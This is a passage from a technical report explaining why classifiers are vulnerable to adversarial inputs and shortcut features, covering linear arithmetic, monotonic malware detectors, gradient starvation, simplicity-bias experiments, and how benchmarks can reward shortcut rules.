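An attacker on a spam filter adds a few words with large weights. On images, an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Let the score s be a weighted sum of n pixel values plus a constant, as in logistic regression, and let wᵢ be the weight of pixel i. Suppose the attacker can raise or lower each pixel by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, they add e to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract e from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then contributes e × |wᵢ|, so the total change is

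e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Random noise has a much smaller effect. If each pixel moves up or down by e with equal probability, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and its typical size, the standard deviation, is

e × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

If all the weights have size m, this equals e × m × √n, so the random change grows only with √n, while the deliberate change grows with n.

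For example, an image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of e = 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. With m = 0.1, the deliberate change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, while random noise of the same size typically moves it by 0.1. If the score is a log-odds, a change of 10 can turn odds of 148 to 1 for one label into 148 to 1 for the other. The random change multiplies the odds by about 1.1.

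A classifier can therefore handle noisy images very well and still fail against an attacker. Random noise would have to produce a change 100 standard deviations from its average to match the attack in this example, which will not happen in any realistic number of tests.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this derivation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the test images. After they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight, it misclassified 99%. They also attacked a linear softmax classifier, which extends logistic regression to all ten digits. It misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong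 answers.

A shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 is large and visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each MNIST pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so a person can still read the digit easily.

Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they are too linear. Many researchers at the time blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. But developers build these networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such parts are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around a given image, the derivation applies there, with the slope of the network's error with respect to each pixel replacing the fixed weight.

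Their attack on networks uses only these slopes and takes a single step, yet it worked on every network in their experiments. One digit network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another network misclassified 87.15% of small colour photographs after a shift of 0.1. Training a digit network on images with random noise hardly helped, as the difference between n and √n would suggest. Its error rate under attack was still 86–90%.

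Goodfellow and colleagues also used the theory to explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. If networks trained on the same data all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. To test this, they made adversarial images for a deep network and gave them to a linear softmax classifier and a model that compares each image with stored templates. When the deep network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and the template model did so 54.3% of the time. This supports a shared linear component, though Goodfellow and colleagues accept that this component does not explain all of the network's mistakes.

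Networks with a hidden layer have an advantage over linear classifiers because they can represent a function that stays flat around each training example and still rises steeply between examples with different labels. A linear score cannot do this because it changes at the same rate everywhere. Ordinary training does not optimize for such a function, however, and for some problems a robust rule is provably more complex than a merely accurate one. When Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial images in training, a digit-recognition network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

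### Does the number of features matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the derivation accounts for how the attacker's change grows with n but ignores that the ordinary score grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n increases, the ratio between the two stays constant, so extra pixels make the classifier no easier to fool.

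They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the number of pixels by about 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. The change needed to fool it on 99% of the images was also about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, and it looked equally large to a person.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is entirely black for one label and entirely white for the other. The trained classifier gives near-zero weights to the pixels in the left half and equal weights to those in the right half. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also place such an image between the two labels.

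The derivation and the objection are compatible. The attack changes the label when e × m × n is greater than the size of the ordinary score, so the smallest shift that works is

e = |s| / (m × n)

In the example with 10,000 pixels, m × n is 1,000. Suppose we measure each pixel from mid-grey, so that its value runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If every pixel supports the same label as strongly as it can, the score is 500 and the attacker must shift each pixel by 0.5, which turns the whole image grey. If the evidence from the pixels mostly cancels out and the score is only 5, a shift of 0.005 is enough. The classifier is fragile when the score is small compared with the evidence that went into it. Adding features makes it more fragile if they add weights without adding much to the score, but enlarging an image does not do that.

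A linear classifier can also be fragile because of the features it relies on, as with the two decision trees at the start. If one feature is always 1 or −1, another is always 0.01 or −0.01, and the sign of each always matches the label, a rule based on the second feature is as accurate as one based on the first, but a change about 100 times smaller can fool it.

Tanay and Griffin call the shift from the first kind of rule to the second "boundary tilting", because the classifier's boundary turns towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. They prove that tilting can make a classifier almost arbitrarily easy to fool while barely reducing its accuracy. In one of their examples, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the data.

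Training can produce this tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise, so that no sensible rule could label every image correctly. With a penalty on large weights, the linear classifier ignored most of the noise images, and its weights turned only about 3 degrees from the ideal ones. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image, and its weights turned about 87 degrees. Faint, noise-like changes then fooled it, much like the changes that fool deep networks. The penalty was less reliable when they rescaled the pixels first. After one standard rescaling, changes of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool the classifier, although its error rate on ordinary test images was only 1.5%.

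Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, but they did not test this on networks. They also say that nobody knew at the time how to regularise deep networks effectively.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) questioned the claim about networks more directly by tracing the exact linear pieces of a network between ordinary images and their adversarial versions. If the network were linear around each image, the path would stay within one piece, but it crossed many. Paths in the direction of the attack also tended to cross more pieces than paths in random directions. Crossing many pieces rules out exact local linearity, but it is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, since neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and Goodfellow and colleagues had themselves described the scores along such a path as piecewise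 linear.

The explanation for neural networks therefore remains open. For additive classifiers, the arithmetic is undisputed, but it shows only that they are easy to fool when their evidence largely cancels out or when they depend on features that an attacker can change with little effort.

### Simple classifiers that resist added content

Some simple classifiers do not fail in this way, so simplicity alone does not explain why a classifier is easy to fool. The template model in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments gives a label high confidence only when an image is close to a stored example. Under the same attack it was wrong on 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test images. They also tested the classifiers on images of random noise, and counted an error if any digit got a probability above one half. The linear softmax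 classifier made this error on 59.8% of the images and the template model on none. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, whereas similarity to a template shrinks. However, the template model generalises poorly to digits that do not closely match a template.

Monotonic classifiers address added content directly. A classifier f is monotonic if raising any feature can never lower its score:

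if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The simplest example is a weighted sum with no negative weights. In the spam filter, "winner" and "prize" would still raise the score, and a word typical of legitimate mail would have a weight of zero. Adding the three legitimate words, or three thousand like them, would then leave the odds at 400 to 1.

The drawback is that the monotonic filter ignores real evidence. The earlier message that also contained "invoice" was more likely to be legitimate, but the filter cannot use that word, so it blocks the message.

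Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this drawback on malicious software, or malware. They first had to find features that an attacker can easily change in one direction only. For instance, a program's author can import extra library functions without using them, but removing an import may break the program. Digital signatures are the reverse. Anyone can strip a signature from a program, but few malware authors can obtain one from a trusted company, so they defined that feature as the absence of a trusted signature. They dropped features that an attacker could change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

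Across five test periods, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6%, with 0.9% false alarms. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It reflects both the monotonic constraint and the removal of half the features, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

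Flagging a program if either classifier flagged it recovered most of the loss. Together, the two classifiers detected 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, which an attacker could not hide by adding content. The remaining 17%, caught only by the other classifier, could still be disguised to evade detection.

Their classifier consisted of 1,000 decision trees, but a weighted sum without negative weights has the same guarantee, so the security does not come from the number of trees. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves a converse, that any classifier resisting this type of attack can be rewritten as a monotonic one after a suitable change to the features. A feature that looks harmless can break the guarantee. For example, it is hard to remove readable text from a program, but an attacker can easily lower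 the proportion of a particular byte by adding text that does not contain it.

Herzog and colleagues tried to keep the guarantee without losing as much accuracy. They point out that the first layer of a standard neural network adds up features just as logistic regression does, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones before the later layers process them. Their detector replaces this first sum with a maximum. It converts each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers, keeps the largest value in each position, and adds these values with non-negative weights. Suppose a malicious feature has the value 3 in some position, and an attacker adds two harmless features with the value −2. The sum falls from 3 to −1, but the maximum stays at 3.

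This works because a maximum is closer to the person's rule, in which one unwanted offer is enough to make a message spam. Herzog and colleagues trained the detector on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. They tried five kinds of attack, each adding as many as 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, and none evaded detection. They also report state-of-the-art performance on unaltered apps. The part of the detector that provides the guarantee is simple, though the full detector also relies on a large text encoder to convert the features.

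Monotonic classifiers only stop attackers from evading detection by adding harmless content. Microsoft notes that an attacker can still evade such a model by removing malicious features, and Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and disguise from their tests. A spammer who writes "vi@gra" for "Viagra" removes one feature and adds another, which gets past a monotonic word filter if the new spelling has no weight. The guarantee also doesn't protect legitimate senders. Someone could try to get a rival's newsletter blocked by slipping spam words into the newsletter, and no other content would lower its score.

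### Linear probes in language models

Researchers still use additive classifiers to study language models. A language model represents each piece of the text it processes as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers typically fit the probe's weights by logistic regression on labeled examples, without changing the language model.

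A probe can detect properties that a spam filter misses if the filter only checks which words appear. The probe reads a language model's activations, which already combine the words and can reflect their order. A property that depends on a combination of words, even an exclusive or (exactly one of two words appears), may correspond to a single direction in the activations, which a weighted sum can detect.

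Training still cannot identify the direction the probe's developer intended if another direction always agrees with it in the training data. Suppose one direction tracks whether a statement is true and another tracks whether it is familiar, and every true statement in the training set is familiar while every false one is unfamiliar. If the statements vary three times as much along the familiarity direction as along the truth direction, they lie at (1, 3) and (−1, −3), like the two training points in the example at the start. Logistic regression then relies mostly on familiarity.

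The probe therefore labels a true but unfamiliar statement, at (1, −3), as false, even without an attacker. The developer could fix this without a more complex classifier by adding equal numbers of unfamiliar true statements and familiar false ones to the training data. Familiarity would then no longer predict the label, and its weight would fall to zero.

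## Why neural networks settle on the simplest predictive feature

A neural network can represent rules that a sum of separate pieces of evidence cannot. In the earlier exclusive-or example, a message is unwanted if it has exactly one of two features. A network can represent this rule with two hidden units. Both units count the features present, the second subtracts 1 from its count, and each outputs zero instead of a negative result. The network's score is the first output minus twice the second. A message with neither feature scores 0, one with a single feature scores 1, and one with both scores 2 − 2 = 0, so a threshold of one half separates the unwanted messages from the others.

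Training won't necessarily find such weights, even though they exist. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the training labels. Very different sets of weights can reach a loss near zero. If a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label in the training data, a network could use either or both. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce networks that rely on the simpler one.

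### Gradient starvation

One explanation is that gradient descent learns little from examples the network already classifies correctly and confidently. With the logistic loss, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. This probability is about 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.0025 once the network gives the correct label odds of 400 to 1, so the example then has one two-hundredth of its original influence. If one feature was enough to reach those odds, little signal remains for learning any other.

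The two training points from the start, (1, 3) and (−1, −3), show this even in logistic regression. The weights grow in a 1:3 ratio, so the features contribute to the score in a 1:9 ratio. When the score reaches 6, the first feature contributes only 0.6. Without the second feature, training would have to continue until the first contributed all 6.

The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They proved that, for very wide networks and two interacting features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof approximates the network's output as a linear function of its weights.

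They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two labels, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, common regularisation methods and a different architecture did not bring back the curved boundary.

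Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and either gives zero training loss. They argue that once the network follows the arrows, it has no errors left from which to learn chess, though learning the arrows is harmless in itself.

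Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on large output scores. This limits how confident the network can become from its first feature, which leaves some signal for the others. They tested it on classifying hair as blond or dark in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% on blond men, the worst group. A variant of the penalty with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy to 91.6%.

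In another test, Pezeshki and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the label in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. The penalised network still learned colour, but it also learned the digit shapes. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tuned every method on the test data, as is usual for this task. Colour also predicted the training labels 80–90% of the time, while random errors in the labels limited shape to 75%, so colour was the better predictor as well as the easier one to learn.

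### Experiments with competing features

A cleaner test needs features that predict the label equally well and differ only in complexity. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built such data from two kinds of feature. A linear feature is between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one threshold gives the label. A slab feature has several separate intervals whose labels alternate, and with five intervals a classifier needs a boundary with four linear pieces. They define a feature's simplicity by this number of pieces.

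Their main dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Each of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

To find out which features a trained network used, they randomised chosen features in the test data by replacing their values with those from randomly drawn examples. This broke the features' connection with the label and left everything else unchanged. They then measured how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. The network depends on a feature if randomising it reduces this ranking score to 0.50, and ignores the feature if the score stays the same.

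| Simplest feature | Other features | Ranking score with the simplest randomised | Ranking score with all others randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 249 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 49 seven-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when 249 other features were available. The third row shows that simplicity is relative. Networks ignored five-slab features when a linear feature was present, but relied on a single five-slab feature when the alternatives had seven slabs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. The same networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

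The last row comes from images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. All four used only the digit, and replacing the photographs at random did not change their predictions. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

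They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, on data with a linear feature, a three-slab feature and random noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature were much larger than those on the slab feature, which had hardly moved from their random starting values.

The bias can also reduce ordinary test accuracy. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the seven-slab features still predicted it perfectly. Six networks had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, and randomising all the seven-slab features barely changed these accuracies. The networks had been chosen from 180 combinations of training settings, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Gradient starvation does not fully explain the result either, since examples where the linear feature predicts the wrong label should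 keep influencing the weights. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which suggests that the networks memorised most of these examples instead of learning the slab features from them.

Relying on one feature also makes a network easy to attack. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all 50 features would resist larger alterations, because an attacker would have to change many features at once. Unlike the words in the spam filter, every feature here points to the correct label, so each one makes the total harder to reverse. The trained networks lacked this protection. Shah and colleagues found a single small alteration that fooled a network on many different inputs, and on the combined images 99.3% of the alteration fell on the digit.

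Two standard remedies did not remove the bias. One was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. It helped when all features were equally complex, because different networks learned different features. When one noisy linear feature was simpler than the rest, every network learned that feature and made the same mistakes. In this test, which used a noisier linear feature than before, ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75% accuracy.

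Adversarial training, which includes altered inputs in the training data, raised robust accuracy on the combined images from almost zero to 98–99%, but the networks still ignored the photographs, which were the complex feature. Shah and colleagues had more success when they first trained a network on complex features alone and then introduced the linear one. That network kept some of its reliance on the complex features.

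These datasets make it unusually easy to define a feature and its complexity. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier work had used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues present the link to shortcuts in real data as a hypothesis. If shortcuts are usually simpler than the intended features, simplicity bias would explain why networks depend on them so heavily.

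### Predictive features and available features

In real data, a network may favour a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, called these properties predictivity and availability and varied them separately. They generated inputs from two hidden features, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that matched it no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant before mixing both features into a list of 100 numbers.

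Since they had generated the data, they knew how much the best possible classifier should rely on each feature. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. The subtraction matters because using a shortcut is sometimes correct. A feature that is right 85% of the time can add useful evidence to one that is right 90% of the time.

Networks favoured the more available of two equally predictive features, and they favoured even a less predictive shortcut if it was available enough. This bias towards available features was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to introduce it.

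This result differs from the two-point example, in which logistic regression relied mostly on the feature with the larger scale. The two features there always agreed, so the data could not determine how to divide the weight between them. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is sometimes wrong. The examples on which the features disagree show how reliable each one is, and a linear model can compensate for a larger scale with a smaller weight.

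Hermann and colleagues support the experiments with an approximate analysis of wide networks with one hidden layer. Let a be the scale of a feature and μ the distance of its average value from zero within each label, before scaling. A larger μ means a more predictive feature. In a linear network, the scale produces no bias. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass them on unchanged, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

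a × μ

A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. By this rule, the weaker feature has more influence when its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the stronger one. The rule gives the direction of the preference but not the number of mistakes it will cause.

The area a feature covers in an image has a similar effect to scale. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that shape was less predictive. In photographs of birds, the background influenced the network more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings. This could help explain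 why image networks often use backgrounds or textures as shortcuts.

Outside constructed data, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from how strongly it correlates with the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied that correlation and found that strengthening it also increased the shortcut's measured availability. When an image dataset contained several shortcuts, the measurement could also miss one that the network learned later than another, because its measured availability was low.

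### How the same bias can help accuracy and harm robustness

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that training can produce a network that classifies new inputs well but is easy to attack, even though a robust network exists. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on data that form k clusters, each with its own label. The cluster centres are far apart and lie in nearly perpendicular directions.

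A robust solution gives each cluster its own hidden unit, which is active only for inputs near that cluster. An attacker then has to move an input a distance comparable to the gap between clusters to change its label. This distance grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of values in each input.

Gradient descent finds a different network. If the training set includes examples from every cluster and training reaches a low enough loss, the network labels nearly all new inputs correctly. This holds for any number of hidden units, so spare capacity does not lead to harmful overfitting. But the network's output near any input depends on the directions of all k clusters, although only one is relevant. An attacker can move the input a little in all these directions at once, and the small effects add up. The distance needed to change the label is proportional to √(d/k). Ignoring constant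 factors, that is 20 for 10,000 numbers per input and 25 clusters, compared with 100 for the robust network.

The fragile network resembles a linear classifier that adds up the evidence from every cluster, so many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in its output. The same alteration, with its sign reversed for the other label, fools every network that training could reach in this setting, on almost every input. This matches what Goodfellow and colleagues observed: an image that fools one network often fools others. A nearest-neighbour classifier would also label new inputs correctly when the clusters are compact, but fooling it would take a change proportional to √d.

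Shah and colleagues' networks were fragile because they used only one of the many features available, while those in Frei and colleagues' proof are fragile because they respond to many directions when one would be enough. In both cases the trained rule is close to linear, and a robust alternative needs a more complicated boundary. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer trained on clustered data, so it establishes that accuracy and fragility can have the same cause, but not how often they do.

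### Why simplicity bias usually helps

Without a bias of this kind, it would be hard to explain why large networks work at all. They often have far more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using a problem small enough to count every possible rule. Each input has seven yes-or-no values, so there are 128 possible inputs. The network trains on 64 and must predict the labels of the other 64. About 18 quintillion rules fit any training set, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance.

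Mingard and colleagues gave a network random weights 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which rule it computed each time. They measured the complexity of a rule by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased, so the preference for simple rules was present before gradient descent began. Gradient starvation is a separate mechanism that operates during training.

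To test whether this preference causes good generalisation, they weakened it by using larger random starting weights, which make complex rules more likely in networks with one type of hidden unit. Networks with the weaker preference and those with the stronger one all fitted the 64 training examples. When the true rule was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes on the other 64 inputs. When the rule was very complex, both kinds did badly, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem.

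A moderate weakening had a large effect because the number of rules roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity. In a standard network, the probability of each rule falls fast enough with complexity to cancel this growth. In the weakened network, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average rule, but complex rules dominated because there were so many more of them.

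Wilson uses an older theorem to explain why the number of weights matters less than people often assume. If a trained model compresses to C bits and has n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(C × ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For example, suppose a network is trained on 50,000 examples and compresses to 8,000 bits. With 95% confidence, its error on new data is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. A million uncompressed 32-bit weights would make the bound larger than 100% and therefore useless. A network with many weights can still have a useful guarantee if its trained weights compress well. Wilson argues that any flexible model with a preference for simple solutions, not just a neural network, can benefit in the same way.

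The theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. A rule that follows the red arrows in a chess book is very short, so the theorem would give it an excellent guarantee for other positions from the same book, but none for a real game. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation protects against overfitting when the dominant feature is reliable in the test data, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that may be noise. Whether the bias helps or harms therefore depends largely on whether the simplest predictive feature is the intended one.

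### Transformers and larger models

There is less evidence about transformers. Shah and colleagues tested fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and Hermann and colleagues used fully connected networks and ResNet-18 in their main experiments. Wilson claims that transformers have a soft preference for compressible solutions, which makes a similar bias plausible but is not enough to predict which of two competing features a transformer will use.

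*Sometimes less is more* (2026) studies this question by comparing transformers with fully connected networks on parity features. A parity feature indicates whether an odd number of bits in a group are 1, which extends exclusive or to more than two inputs. A feature counts as more available when its group is shorter, and its predictivity is the share of examples in which it matches the label. An experimenter can therefore set a short, unreliable feature against a longer, more reliable one.

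Researchers disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* lists several proposals, including features that change slowly across inputs, features that a linear probe can read from an untrained network, and rules with short descriptions. These measures can rank the same features differently. For instance, parity over a hundred bits has a short description, but it changes whenever any one bit flips, so it is among the least smooth features possible. A prediction that a transformer will learn the simplest feature is testable only once someone has specified the measure of simplicity.

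Making a network larger does not appear to remove the bias in the networks tested so far. Shah and colleagues still found it with 2,000 hidden units, Frei and colleagues' result holds for any number of hidden units, and Hermann and colleagues found that greater depth strengthened it. But these networks were tiny compared with current language models, and each was trained on a single narrow task. A language model learns from far more varied text, where a shortcut that works in one context may fail in another, and none of these experiments measures how much that variety helps.

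## How a benchmark can reward the wrong rule

When a network learns a shortcut because it is easier than the intended feature, testing on held-out data often doesn't reveal it. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the shortcut works there too, and a rule that uses it can score higher than one based only on the intended feature.

### A calculation with one shortcut

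The following example is a calculation made for this report, not a published experimental result. Suppose two labels, plus (y = +1) and minus (y = −1), are equally common. The intended feature x is normally distributed, with a mean of +1 for plus inputs and −1 for minus inputs, and a standard deviation of 0.6 for both. A shortcut feature s is either +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Given the label, x and s are independent.

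A classifier that uses only the intended feature labels an input plus when x > 0. It mislabels a plus input if x falls more than 1 below its mean, which is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations. It therefore mislabels 4.8% of plus inputs and, by symmetry, 4.8% of minus inputs. The error rate is the same whether the shortcut is right or wrong, because the classifier doesn't use the shortcut.

The best possible classifier adds up the evidence from both features. This is the naive Bayes rule, and here its independence assumption is exactly true. The evidence from each feature is

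intended feature: 2x / 0.6² = 5.56x

shortcut: s × log (0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20s

The classifier chooses plus when 5.56x + 2.20s > 0. If the shortcut points to plus, x only has to be above −0.396. If the shortcut points to minus, x has to be above 0.396. For a plus input, the error rates are therefore

shortcut right: x falls 1.396 / 0.6 = 2.33 standard deviations below its mean, in 1.0% of cases

shortcut wrong: x falls 0.604 / 0.6 = 1.01 standard deviations below its mean, in 15.7% of cases

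average: 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 15.7% = 2.5%

| Rule for choosing plus | Average error | Error where the shortcut is right | Error where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended feature only: x > 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Best combination: x + 0.396s > 0 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 15.7% |
| Heavier use of the shortcut: x + 0.96s > 0 | 4.8% | 0.05% | 47% |

On a test set of 10,000 inputs, the intended rule makes about 478 mistakes and the best combination about 247. The combination makes 340 fewer mistakes than the intended rule on the 9,000 inputs where the shortcut is right, and 109 more on the 1,000 where the shortcut is wrong. A developer who compares only the totals will choose the combination.

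The combination is the best rule for this source, so even a perfect learner with unlimited data would find it. A more reliable shortcut widens the gap between the rule's two error rates. If the shortcut agrees with the label 99% of the time, the best combination has an average error of only 0.5%, but its error where the shortcut misleads rises to about 39%.

Using the shortcut is still the right decision if it stays 90% reliable and all mistakes are equally serious, because the combination then makes fewer errors than the intended rule. The combination becomes worse once the shortcut is wrong for more than about 26% of inputs. If the shortcut stops predicting the label at all, the combination's average error is 8.3%, compared with 4.8% for the intended rule. The developer cannot learn from the test score how likely such a change is, or who is in the 10% for whom the shortcut is wrong.

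### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" to connect failures that researchers had studied separately. The paper sorts decision rules by how far they generalise. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source. Shortcuts also work on new data from the same source, but fail when the data differ systematically. The intended rule works on both kinds of new data.

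Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they moved the objects to other corners, its accuracy dropped to chance, because it had learned to classify by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. People would classify by shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over position or size.

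The network in this example was fully connected, so it could assign a separate weight to every position. A convolutional network could not have used this particular shortcut because of its design, but it could still have learned to count white pixels.

Real datasets contain similar coincidences. Cows usually stand on grass in photographs, and networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and to use each hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove such coincidences, because collecting more data in the same way repeats them.

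Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured the effect on standard datasets with known shortcuts. They trained ordinary discriminative networks from scratch and chose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training source, as a developer unaware of the shortcut would.

| Dataset | Accuracy on data from the training source | Accuracy on harder data | What makes the data harder |
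|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | Worst group, where the background misleads |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | 92.4% | 50.5% | Worst group, where gender misleads |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | Worst group of comments |
| Camelyon17 (images of cells) | 95.2% | 78.3% | Images from a new hospital |

Li and colleagues also tested three existing training methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. On Waterbirds, these methods reached worst-group accuracies between 28.9% and 32.9%, so none was clearly better than ordinary training. Li and colleagues again chose the settings by ordinary accuracy, which does not reward improving a small group.

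### Adding up evidence from small patches

A high score on a difficult benchmark can come from a simple rule. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built image classifiers that treat a photograph much as a spam filter treats a message, and tested them on ImageNet. This benchmark of photographs with 1,000 possible labels was then the main yardstick for image networks.

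A BagNet classifies an image by processing one small patch at a time. A network converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a weighted sum of these gives the patch's evidence for each label. The BagNet averages the evidence over all patches and picks the label with the highest average. It doesn't use the patches' positions, so it cannot distinguish two wheels and a frame arranged as a bicycle from the same parts scattered around the image. An image of five loose wheels would produce more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

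The BagNet is additive, like naive Bayes, only in how it combines the patches. Within each patch, a deep network can recognise complicated combinations of pixels. Training also fits all the weights jointly, whereas naive Bayes estimates them separately by counting.

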